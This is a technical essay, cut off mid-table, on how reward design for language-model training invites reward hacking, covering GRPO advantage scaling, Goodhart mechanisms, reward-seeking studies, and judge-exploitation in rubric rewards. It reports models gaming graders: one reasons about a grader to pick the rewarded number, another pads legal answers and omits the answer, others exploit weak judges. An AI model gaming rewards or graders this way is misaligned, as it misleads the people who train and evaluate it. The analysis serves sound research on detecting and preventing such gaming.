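Take eight comments on one study, all with the right verdict, four of which contain the word. Four earn 1 + λ and four earn 1. The average is 1 + λ/2, and every reward lies λ/2 away from it, so the standard deviation is λ/2 as well. The advantages are +1 for the comments with the word and −1 for the rest, whatever λ is. A bonus of 0.001 pushes the model towards the word as hard as a bonus of 1,000. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives ±0.94 instead, and most code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so a truly minuscule bonus would fade.)

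*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how strongly training reinforces a rare success in a group with only two reward levels. If *K* of *n* outputs earn the higher reward, each of those outputs has an advantage of √((*n* − *K*)/*K*). If only one comment out of eight contains the word, its advantage is about 2.6.

The size of λ matters when the verdicts differ. Suppose four of the eight verdicts are right, and the word appears in two of the right comments and two of the wrong ones. With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a right verdict raises a comment's advantage by about 2 and the word raises it by about 0.2, the ten-to-one ratio the designer chose. In the unanimous group, the word alone raised it by 2. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) describes the same effect for a small bonus added to a reward for agreeing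 with the majority answer.

Unanimous groups become more common as the model improves. If each of the eight verdicts independently has an 80% chance of being right, all eight are right 17% of the time. At 95% the figure is 66%, and at 98% it is 85%. Policy A accepts everything, so all its groups are unanimous. The bonus therefore has the most influence late in a successful run and early in a run where the model hasn't yet begun to vary its verdicts.

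The same cancellation helps the apt-use reward. Comments with the word get positive advantages on a confounded study and negative ones on a sound study, and the charge *c* cancels just as λ did. If the word is equally common in both groups, the two pushes are the same size, as though the trainers had set *c* to 1, which is well inside the range from 1/6 to 8/3.

### Dropping the division

Trainers can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of this standard deviation as the key difference among the three training methods, all of them common. Without the division, the advantages in the unanimous group become +λ/2 and −λ/2. With λ = 0.01, they are ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for verdicts in a group where half are right.

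The bonus is back to its intended size, but it still pushes the model in the same direction. Nothing in a unanimous group counteracts it, so small pushes can add up over a long run. Many trainers also use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates by their recent size. If nearly every group is unanimous, this rescaling could restore some of the bonus's strength.

The division does little harm when a reward is yes or no. With eight outputs, the standard deviation of such a reward is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight agree, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this bound for recommender systems and shows that it does not hold for fractional rewards. For example, if 40 people name items they would like, a hit on an item that only one of them named can get the same advantage as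 a hit on an item that all 40 named. A word bonus added to a verdict reward is also fractional.

Experiments suggest that leaving out the division usually does little harm. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), omitting it improved both quality and diversity when the scores came from a noisy reward model, and made little difference when the rewards were sparse and exact. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the calculation on grade-school maths with a small model, and their final accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

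In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with it but failed to settle on the format. This may be because the division had magnified the effect of the format reward, which was worth at most 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

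Liu and colleagues' own method normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. In the unanimous group, the verdicts would then contribute nothing and the word would contribute +λ or −λ, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. But they warn that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, as a word bonus is, the model often maximises the easier one regardless of the weights.

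### Paying the bonus only for right answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negativity, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. It solved 4% of the problems within four tries, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model did almost as well with these weights as with correctness alone, solving 62% of the problems compared with 63%. With equal weights, both models collapsed, whether or not the researchers divided by the standard deviation.

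Their mathematical explanation focuses on hard problems. When none of the sampled answers is correct, the answers in the group differ only in the easy reward, and the division raises that reward to full strength. No fixed weight is safe on every problem, so they give the easy reward only when the answer is correct. With this condition, both models kept their accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar one.

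The experiment probably overstates how much a word bonus would harm verdicts, because a negative answer is wrong on 95% of the problems, whereas a comment can contain "confounding" and still reach the right verdict. Giving the bonus only when the verdict is right does not encourage the model to use the word correctly. With a bonus of λ under this gate, A gets 0.6 + 0.6λ, B gets 0.8 + 0.32λ and C gets 0.8 + 0.8λ, so C still beats B. When all eight verdicts are right, every comment passes the gate, and the comments with the word get the same +1 as before.

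### Paying for one task among several

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Where the tasks compete for effort, paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. In the simplest case, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so any bonus for one task draws all the effort into it. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the employer can do better with a flat wage, even when it can measure one task accurately.

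A language model doesn't get tired, and one more word takes little space, so writing "confounding" shouldn't use up effort that the model needs for checking. Rewarding brevity is closer to Holmström and Milgrom's case. When Li and colleagues rewarded the larger model equally for correctness and for answers under 200 tokens, it cut its answers to about nine tokens, losing the space it had used for reasoning, and solved 22% of the problems instead of 63%.

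Under GRPO, however, the more the word influences the update, the less the verdict does. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the total, because the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of outputs. In the evenly mixed group above, the word would account for half of that total with a bonus of 1 and about 1% with a bonus of 0.1. In a unanimous group, it accounts for the whole total. So the economists' advice seems to carry over. If nobody can measure grounded use, giving no reward for the word may be better than giving a small one.

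### Four ways for the word to stop tracking judgement

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Any of them could affect the word reward, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the real quality plus random error, the highest scores are partly due to quality and partly due to luck. Even B uses the word wrongly in 27% of the comments that contain it, so selecting B's comments by the word also selects those mistakes. A more accurate measure reduces this problem, but any imperfect measure will still have it to some degree.

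In *extremal* Goodhart, training pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The link between "confounding" and good judgement comes from ordinary writing, where people use the word occasionally. It provides little evidence about comments that use the word thirty times, or about a reviewer who uses it in every comment. Rewarding at most one mention per comment removes the incentive to repeat the word, but still rewards the reviewer for always including it.

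The *causal* variant is probably the most important here. In ordinary writing, noticing a confounder leads a reviewer both to use the word and to reach the right verdict. Training a model to produce the word directly doesn't teach it to notice confounders. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. The trainers have repeated the vitamin researchers' mistake, because the correlation between the word and good verdicts is itself confounded, and collecting more comments from ordinary reviewers wouldn't fix that.

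*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with different goals who exploits the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A model would count as adversarial if it worked out that its grader searches for "confounding" and wrote the word for that reason, but not if it had merely picked up the habit of writing it.

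### Rising and then falling

Proxy and true reward often rise together before they diverge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with language models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

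One of their methods, best-of-*n*, samples *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. The gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*) and peaked at *d* = α/(2β), where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using *n* up to 1,000, and it held up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the damage.

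Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because with noise alone the score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the proxy. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but that may not be true of models in 2026.

Optimizing for a proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran about 30,000 experiments in small artificial environments, and the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of them. They explain the drop with geometry, in which the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and each reward increases in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, at least until the path reaches a face. The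 path then has to turn and follow the face, which can lower the true reward.

If a comment can earn only a single point for using the word, the reward can't increase further once the word appears in every comment. Any harm the reward does to the word or the verdicts should then level off. A reward for each additional mention has no such limit.

Trainers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, and *Correlated Proxies* proposes a version of this penalty as a defence against reward hacking. The penalty may not offer much protection here, because adding one word is a small move. Suppose the model starts as B and begins to behave as though every check had come out positive. It then uses the word every time and rejects everything, at an average KL divergence of only about 1, compared with up to about 10 in the best-of-*n* experiments.

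### Habit or strategy

A model can form a habit of naming a concept without using it because comments containing the word scored better, or it can reason about what the grader rewards and write that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, defines *reward-seeking* as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may instead be hacking its reward out of habit. The researchers saw reward-seeking when they asked a model still in training for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

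A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so reading its reasoning doesn't reliably detect this. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the belief by training one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders prefer one style of code and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style that graders prefer in its documents, beliefs about the grader are affecting what the model does.

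This gap tended to grow across snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, while the gaps for other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The gap was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The o3 trend comes from a single run, so we can't use it to estimate how common reward-seeking is in released models.

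The same experiment would work for "confounding". One copy of the model would learn that graders reward the word and users dislike it, and the other would learn the reverse. If the word is just a habit, both copies should use it about equally often.

The repair depends on whether the model has a habit or is seeking reward. A model with a habit will probably write the word whether or not anyone is grading, so trainers can expose the habit by changing the studies. A reward-seeking model might use the word correctly in any test it recognises, but elsewhere go back to naming the concept without using it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward.

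### When a word reward is harmless

A word reward is harmless when the trainers want the word itself. For example, a medicine leaflet may have to include a fixed warning, and a program may need a particular tag before it can read the model's answer. Nobody takes the tag as a sign of good judgement, so a model that always writes it misleads no one. C is also harmless to a reader who looks only at its verdicts.

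Rewarding the word only on studies that are known to be confounded amounts to setting *c* to zero, so A and C earn 0.4 and B earns 0.32. The trainers have to include sound studies and penalize the word there.

A magnified bonus can help if it tracks something useful. Gwak and Ritter's bonus depended on patterns in the model's confidence as it wrote. It raised a small model's average accuracy on four maths and science tests by about two percentage points, compared with the same training without the bonus. Rewarding a concept name could help in a similar way if writing the name often led the model to look for the problem.

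That suggests a temporary use for the bonus. If a model never considers confounding, it may never write a comment that catches it, and the verdict reward then has nothing to reinforce. Briefly rewarding the word might get such comments started, though this is speculative. Trainers who try this should check how the model uses the word after they remove the bonus, because a verdict reward doesn't discourage empty uses of the word that the model has already learned.

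## Rewarding words by counting them

The payoffs above are for three hypothetical policies. A few teams have trained real models on rewards that count words, and their results only partly match the calculations.

In *Better Call Reward*, a formula scored legal answers on how lawyerly they looked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told it to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

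*r* = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The researchers measured each quantity in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, with a cutoff at 3 in either direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, or even on whether there is one. After 476 GRPO updates, they tested the model on 320 new questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
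| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Legal terms became eleven times as common but still appeared only about once per response, which is hardly enough to count as stuffing. Accuracy collapsed because answers were missing from the responses. The model also had little legal judgement to lose. Before training, it was right only 55.6% of the time when it gave an answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

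The average reward rose by about 2.2 points during training. Based on the published averages, the extra 86 words per response added roughly 0.4 of a point, so most of the gain must have come from citations and legal terms. But the extra length probably did most of the damage. The researchers didn't train a model with a reward for legal terms alone, so we can't tell whether rewarding vocabulary would have made the model's answers worse. They also did only one training run, with a single set of weights.

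### Declining to answer, or running out of room

*Better Call Reward* proves that never answering is optimal under this reward, assuming the model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without a final answer. Omitting the answer then does not lower the reward, so a policy that never answers scores at least as high as any policy whose text has the same features. It scores strictly higher than a policy that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", because such a short reply scores about −1.1.

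This result is weaker than it sounds. A long response earns the same reward with or without an answer at the end, so the reward discourages short answers but gives the model no reason to leave the answer out of a long response. The proof explains why the reward didn't preserve the answers, but not why the answer rate fell by 79 percentage points.

A simpler explanation is that the model reached the length limit before it gave an answer. The researchers capped every response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in both training and testing. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, far more than fit in 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The prompt asked for the answer last, so a response that reached the limit was cut off before the answer.

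The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish them, but they leave that to future work. Running out of room seems more likely to be the main cause, because it doesn't require the model to prefer not answering. Either way, the model gained reward by writing text that didn't help the person asking.

The model may have kept its legal ability and only stopped showing it, though these results can't establish that. Accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. On a separate set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one right answer out of five.

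The researchers suggest adding a reward for correct answers, and estimate that its weight would have to exceed about 2 before a bare correct answer could score as well as a long lawyerly one. They also suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit. Both of these changes are easy to make, and the second would be worth making in almost any reward that includes length.

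### A diagnostic built from the same parts

The researchers had built a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that look lawyerly regardless of their quality. It combined citations, legal terms and length into a number between 0 and 1. Before training, responses scored from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, nearly all of them scored close to 0.99, so the researchers could no longer use the score to tell good responses from bad ones.

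Length outweighed everything else in the scoring formula, and an extra citation barely changed the score. When asked about a contract clause, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" and scored 0.445. The trained model restated the clause for 203 words without answering, included no citations and none of the listed legal terms, and scored 0.988.

Better weights wouldn't have solved the underlying problem, which is that the diagnostic counted the same things as the reward. Training raises whatever the reward counts, so such a diagnostic will rise whether the answers get better or worse. It can confirm that training raised the reward, but the reward curve already shows that. To find out whether anything else changed, trainers need a measurement that the reward doesn't include. Here, the share of responses that contained an answer would have been enough, and a few lines of code can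 compute it.

Independence isn't enough, though. The researchers also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The untrained model was right on 50% of the test questions and wrong on 40%, averaging 0.10. The trained model was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, averaging 0.03. A model that is close to guessing loses little on this scale when it stops answering, so the curve stayed almost flat while the share of questions answered fell from 90% to about 11%.

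The citation check was also too weak, because it tested whether case names were formatted like real ones but not whether the cases existed. The researchers found 12 case names in 84 responses, and all of them passed. Five were "Boxx v. Long". Some of the other odd names came from the extraction software, which shortened "International Shoe v. Washington" to "Shoe v. Washington". Anyone who rewards citations should look them up in a database first.

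### Phrases that nobody chose

A reward can favour particular words even if nobody has written a list of them. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained another small model, Gemma2-2B, against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a rater would prefer. The reward kept rising while the responses got worse. When asked to outline a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, the trained model wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks".

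Fu and colleagues describe this as inserting high-scoring words into otherwise incoherent text. The reward model had presumably learned that such vocabulary went with good answers on technical subjects, much as "confounding" goes with good reviews. On a standard set of prompts, a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in only 0.4% of comparisons. Long-winded and off-topic responses also contributed to that figure. Fu and colleagues give examples of each pattern but don't count them, so we don't know how much the stray phrases contributed.

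They fixed this by limiting how much reward any response could earn. They subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1, so beyond a certain point more cosmic threads added almost no reward. The trained model then won about 71% of comparisons, after an adjustment for length. But when they instead limited rewards by clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running average, the win rate fell to zero, perhaps because the average rose with the inflated scores.

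A limit like this, when applied to a concept name, has the same weakness as rewarding one mention per comment, because the first use still gets the largest reward.

### Paying for a moral decision and its vocabulary

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) combined a capped word reward with a decision reward to get a model to follow one of three moral frameworks when it faced a dilemma. A utilitarian asks which action produces the most good, a deontologist asks what duties and prohibitions apply, and a virtue ethicist asks what the action would show about one's character.

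An and Du started from 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each framework and picked an action, and its choices became the answer key. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will be able to. The keyed answer is to kill him under the utilitarian framework and to refuse under the other two. They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

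The reward for each response had two terms:

- The decision earned +3 if it matched the framework's key, −1 if it didn't and −3 if it was unclear.
- The reasoning earned 0.3 for each different word it used from a hand-picked list for that framework, up to a maximum of 2.

Repeating a word earned nothing extra, and seven different words were enough to reach the cap. An unclear decision earned the lowest reward, which closed the loophole that the legal model's answers had used.

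An and Du argue that the cap rules out superficial alignment, by which they mean framework vocabulary attached to the wrong decision. The cap does keep keywords from outweighing the decision, since a wrong decision with every keyword earns 1 and a right decision with none earns 3. But a right decision with every keyword earns 5, so the model still gains by adding the words, whether or not they had anything to do with its choice.

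The decision also counts for less in training than it does in the reward totals. An and Du sampled four responses per dilemma. If the model picks the right action 80% of the time, all four decisions agree in about 41% of groups, and in those groups only the keywords make the rewards differ. Standard GRPO scales that difference up to full strength, as it did with the small bonus for "confounding".

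They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each framework. The test prompt mentioned no framework, and the alignment score depended only on which actions the model chose.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
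| Trained on virtue ethics | never beat its starting point | | |

The three scores in a row always add up to 1, and the calculation magnifies the differences between them, so 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in 96.4% of dilemmas. These are also the best scores from any point in training, chosen by results on the 50 test dilemmas. That matters little for the utilitarian model, which peaked at the final step, but the deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse.

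An and Du suggest that training on virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned that way. That leaning could hurt by producing more unanimous groups, in which the model learns only about keywords. The link to unanimous groups is a guess, and the published training curves can't confirm it because they don't include the keyword reward.

No ablation (a repeat of the experiment with one component removed) separates the effects of the two reward terms. The results support the claim that the combined reward can shift a small model's decisions towards two of the three frameworks on dilemmas it hasn't seen, and they show that a capped word reward didn't prevent the shift. But we can't tell whether rewarding keywords helped, hurt or made no difference. An and Du rewarded keywords to give the model something to learn from when correct decisions were rare. That is a reasonable idea, but they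 didn't test it.

We also don't learn whether the model's moral vocabulary was grounded, because nobody scored it on the test dilemmas. A run with the decision reward alone would show what the keywords added. Another useful run would reward utilitarian decisions along with deontological vocabulary. If that model made utilitarian choices just as reliably while talking about duty, the words would not be affecting its decisions.

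### A floor for reflection words

Models that reason at length before answering often write "wait" or "let me check" and then recheck a step. These phrases also stand for a concept, roughly noticing a possible mistake. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to keep a model from ceasing to use them.

The goal was to shorten the working of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on maths problems. Rewarding short responses achieved this, but it also cut much of the model's checking on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the model used a reflection word about once every 105 tokens before this training and once every 814 after it, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

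Deng and colleagues could have paid the model for each "wait". Instead they penalised only responses that had unusually few. They counted "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", treating several close together as one, and divided by the number of tokens to get a density *D*. The reward was

*r* = min(0, *D*/*D*₀.₂ − 1)

where *D*₀.₂ is the density that marks off the lowest fifth of responses in the training data. That came to one reflection word per 225 tokens. A response with one per 450 tokens scores −0.5, and a response with none scores −1. Any response at or above the floor scores 0, so a model gains nothing by writing "wait" in every sentence.

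The ablation tested the floor with and without other changes. The figures below are averages over five maths tests, and every trained version was also rewarded for correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens used, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Correct answers only | 81.2% | 102% |
| Plus a reward for short correct answers | 77.4% | 51% |
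| Plus the floor on reflection words | 82.1% | 72% |

The floor recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the reduction in token use. Across the four comparisons in the ablation, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points and increased token use by 23 points.

Deng and colleagues also varied the floor, using a slightly different reward for shortness. Accuracy was 80.8% with the floor at the lowest tenth of responses, 81.6% at the lowest fifth, and 81.0% at the lowest two-fifths, where the model used nearly as many tokens as the original. Requiring more reflection words beyond a modest minimum made responses longer but not more accurate. This pattern supports their conclusion that the benefit comes from discouraging responses with no reflection.

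It's less clear that the words themselves mattered. The model with the floor also wrote about 40% more than the model without it, and the extra working could explain the gain. Comparing it with a floor on length, or on a neutral word such as "next", would help settle this. The word list is also crude, since "but" has many uses that involve no reflection. All the runs in this ablation used one model and one subject.

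A floor suits "wait" because a long solution nearly always gives some occasion for it. "Confounding" belongs in only 40% of the comments in the earlier example. If trainers set a floor for each comment, they would penalise every comment that leaves the word out, just as the original word reward did. They could instead set a floor of, say, 30% on the share of comments that use the word, measured over many comments. Policy B, at 44%, would then be at no disadvantage to policies A and C. This wouldn't make the word informative, but it would keep the word from disappearing without rewarding hollow use.

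### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it usually comes from text the model has already read. But when a model begins to write "wait" more often while being trained with rewards for correct answers, people naturally conclude that the training taught it to reflect. The developers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero reported an "aha moment" of this kind.

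In 18 training runs that each applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that almost never wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the runs, the model still used the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, though the 10.8% is low partly because of the prompt format. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on written examples of reasoning began using the word, typically three or four times per 1,000 tokens.

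So a model can become much better at maths without using the word "wait", and its use of the word is weak evidence of what it learned from the reward. Whether reinforcement learning makes an inherited "wait" more or less common depends on the training recipe. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the word was almost absent until a late stage of pretraining, then appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, although the word itself earned no reward. The model began to write "Wait, wait", and one solution contained the word 36 times. When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same starting point, the word became slightly less common.

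In another experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", which made it use the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then rewarded it for correct answers. After 400 updates, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it didn't write "wait" once in three million tokens. A repeat with a much higher length limit gave almost the same result, so pressure to be brief doesn't explain why the word disappeared.

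This complicates the earlier point that a decision reward doesn't discourage empty words. That point holds in principle if the words have no effect on the answer, but a decision reward removed a planted word almost completely under one recipe and multiplied an inherited one under another. When "Next" was planted instead, its use also fell sharply, to 12% of its starting rate, so much of the loss may have nothing to do with reflection. Trainers can't assume either outcome and will have to count how often the words appear.

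### Whether the reflection does anything

A word that a model inherits can still be grounded. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and the other with a single inserted arithmetic error. They recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences, which is similar to the dependence test described earlier for "confounding".

| | After an error | After correct steps |
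|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word depended on the facts both before and after training, and more strongly after. The second row is close to policy B's 80% and 20%. This contradicts Kou and colleagues' prediction that the word would lose its link to errors, although the model that wrote "Wait, wait" did look as if it had picked up an empty habit. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it measures whether the model flagged them, not whether it corrected them.

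Deng and colleagues provide evidence on whether the checking changes the result. They used a larger model to find where a solution first reached an answer, deleted the rest of the working and had the original model answer from there. This removed 24% of the tokens, and accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.6%. The checking after that point made almost no difference to overall accuracy, though it may have changed some individual answers in each direction. The surplus working was largest on the easier tests.

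Cutting earlier was much more harmful. Accuracy fell to 38.7% when each solution was stopped at the first sentence that began with a reflection word, and to 58.5% when it was stopped at the fifth. These cuts also removed the ordinary working that followed, so they don't isolate the value of reflection, but they do show that not everything after the first "wait" is padding.

Other research is mixed on whether words like "wait" mark real reconsideration. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which reflection after an answer mostly confirmed it, and another in which blocking such words barely hurt models' performance. In a third, changes of direction in the text coincided with changes in the model's apparent internal beliefs. These findings may mean that "wait" often marks a real reconsideration in the middle of a solution but is mostly a formality after the answer, and a formula that counts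 the word rewards both uses equally.

Using a judge model to tell real revisions from ordinary sentences may not help much. Experts labelled 60 of OLMo-3's sentences without knowing which stage of training each came from. From their labels, the model truly revised its work at an estimated rate of 1.3% earlier in training and 15.9% later. One judge model's labels showed a fall instead, from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had mistaken many ordinary sentences for revisions. A second judge model's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did.

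## Rewarding concepts through a rubric and a judge model

A program that counts uses of the word "confounding" gives full credit to a comment saying that confounding is always important, and none to one saying that health-conscious people buy vitamins. A judge model can read what both comments say, so trainers who want to reward content often give it a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria to mark as met or not met. Each prompt can have its own criteria, and anyone can read them, which makes a rubric easier to inspect than a single score for overall quality. Rubrics are most useful where there is no answer key, as in medical advice or explanations of research.

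Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let *g*ₖ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = (Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. A response earns credit for each good thing it contains and each fault it avoids, and the total lies between 0 and 1.

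### A word reward inside a rubric

Here is an invented rubric for the vitamin study.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rejects the study's conclusion | 6 |
| Mentions confounding | 3 |
| Uses clear language | 1 |
| Says that the researchers recorded smoking | −2 |

The comment "Confounding is always important. Reject." scores 12 out of 12. "Health-conscious people buy vitamins, and that could explain the gap. Reject." scores 9 if the judge takes the second criterion literally, because it doesn't contain the word "confounding". A more lenient judge would give both comments full marks, so the second comment, which is better, doesn't score higher under either reading.

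The second criterion rewards writing the word and is worth half as much as the verdict. If every study's rubric includes this criterion, policy A, which always writes the word and accepts every study, outscores policy B, which checks each study. If only the rubrics for confounded studies include it, policy C, which judges as well as B but always writes the word, still outscores B.

Real rubrics contain such items. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" in an explanation of why young children are at risk. Another requires the answer to use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice.

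### A weak judge and a panel of three

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini, a weak, cheap judge, and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so a gap between its marks and the training judge's comes from the judging.

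Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ*J*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ

Here *N*ₖ is 1 if the credit is new and *J*ₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models produced a similar rise, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

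The 65% refers only to new credits, not all credits. A judge can also newly credit a criterion because the model happened to write a different response by chance. As real improvement slows, these chance credits probably make up more of the new credits, so some of the rise may reflect fewer true gains rather than more false ones.

Other measurements suggest that the model first improved and then declined slightly. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, while the strong-judge run reached 0.32. The score given by the weak judge kept rising almost to the end.

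The panel can also be wrong. On responses that human experts had marked, its members agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and GPT-4o-mini was only about four to seven points behind on a 100-point scale. But these were ordinary responses from older models. A judge that does nearly as well on them may do much worse on responses from a model in training, because training gives the model many chances to produce responses that the judge gets wrong.

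### What the judges let through

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. The examples below apply their types to the vitamin study.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Missing conjunct*: accepts one part of a criterion that has several | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a confounder and how it would produce the gap, but the comment only names smoking |
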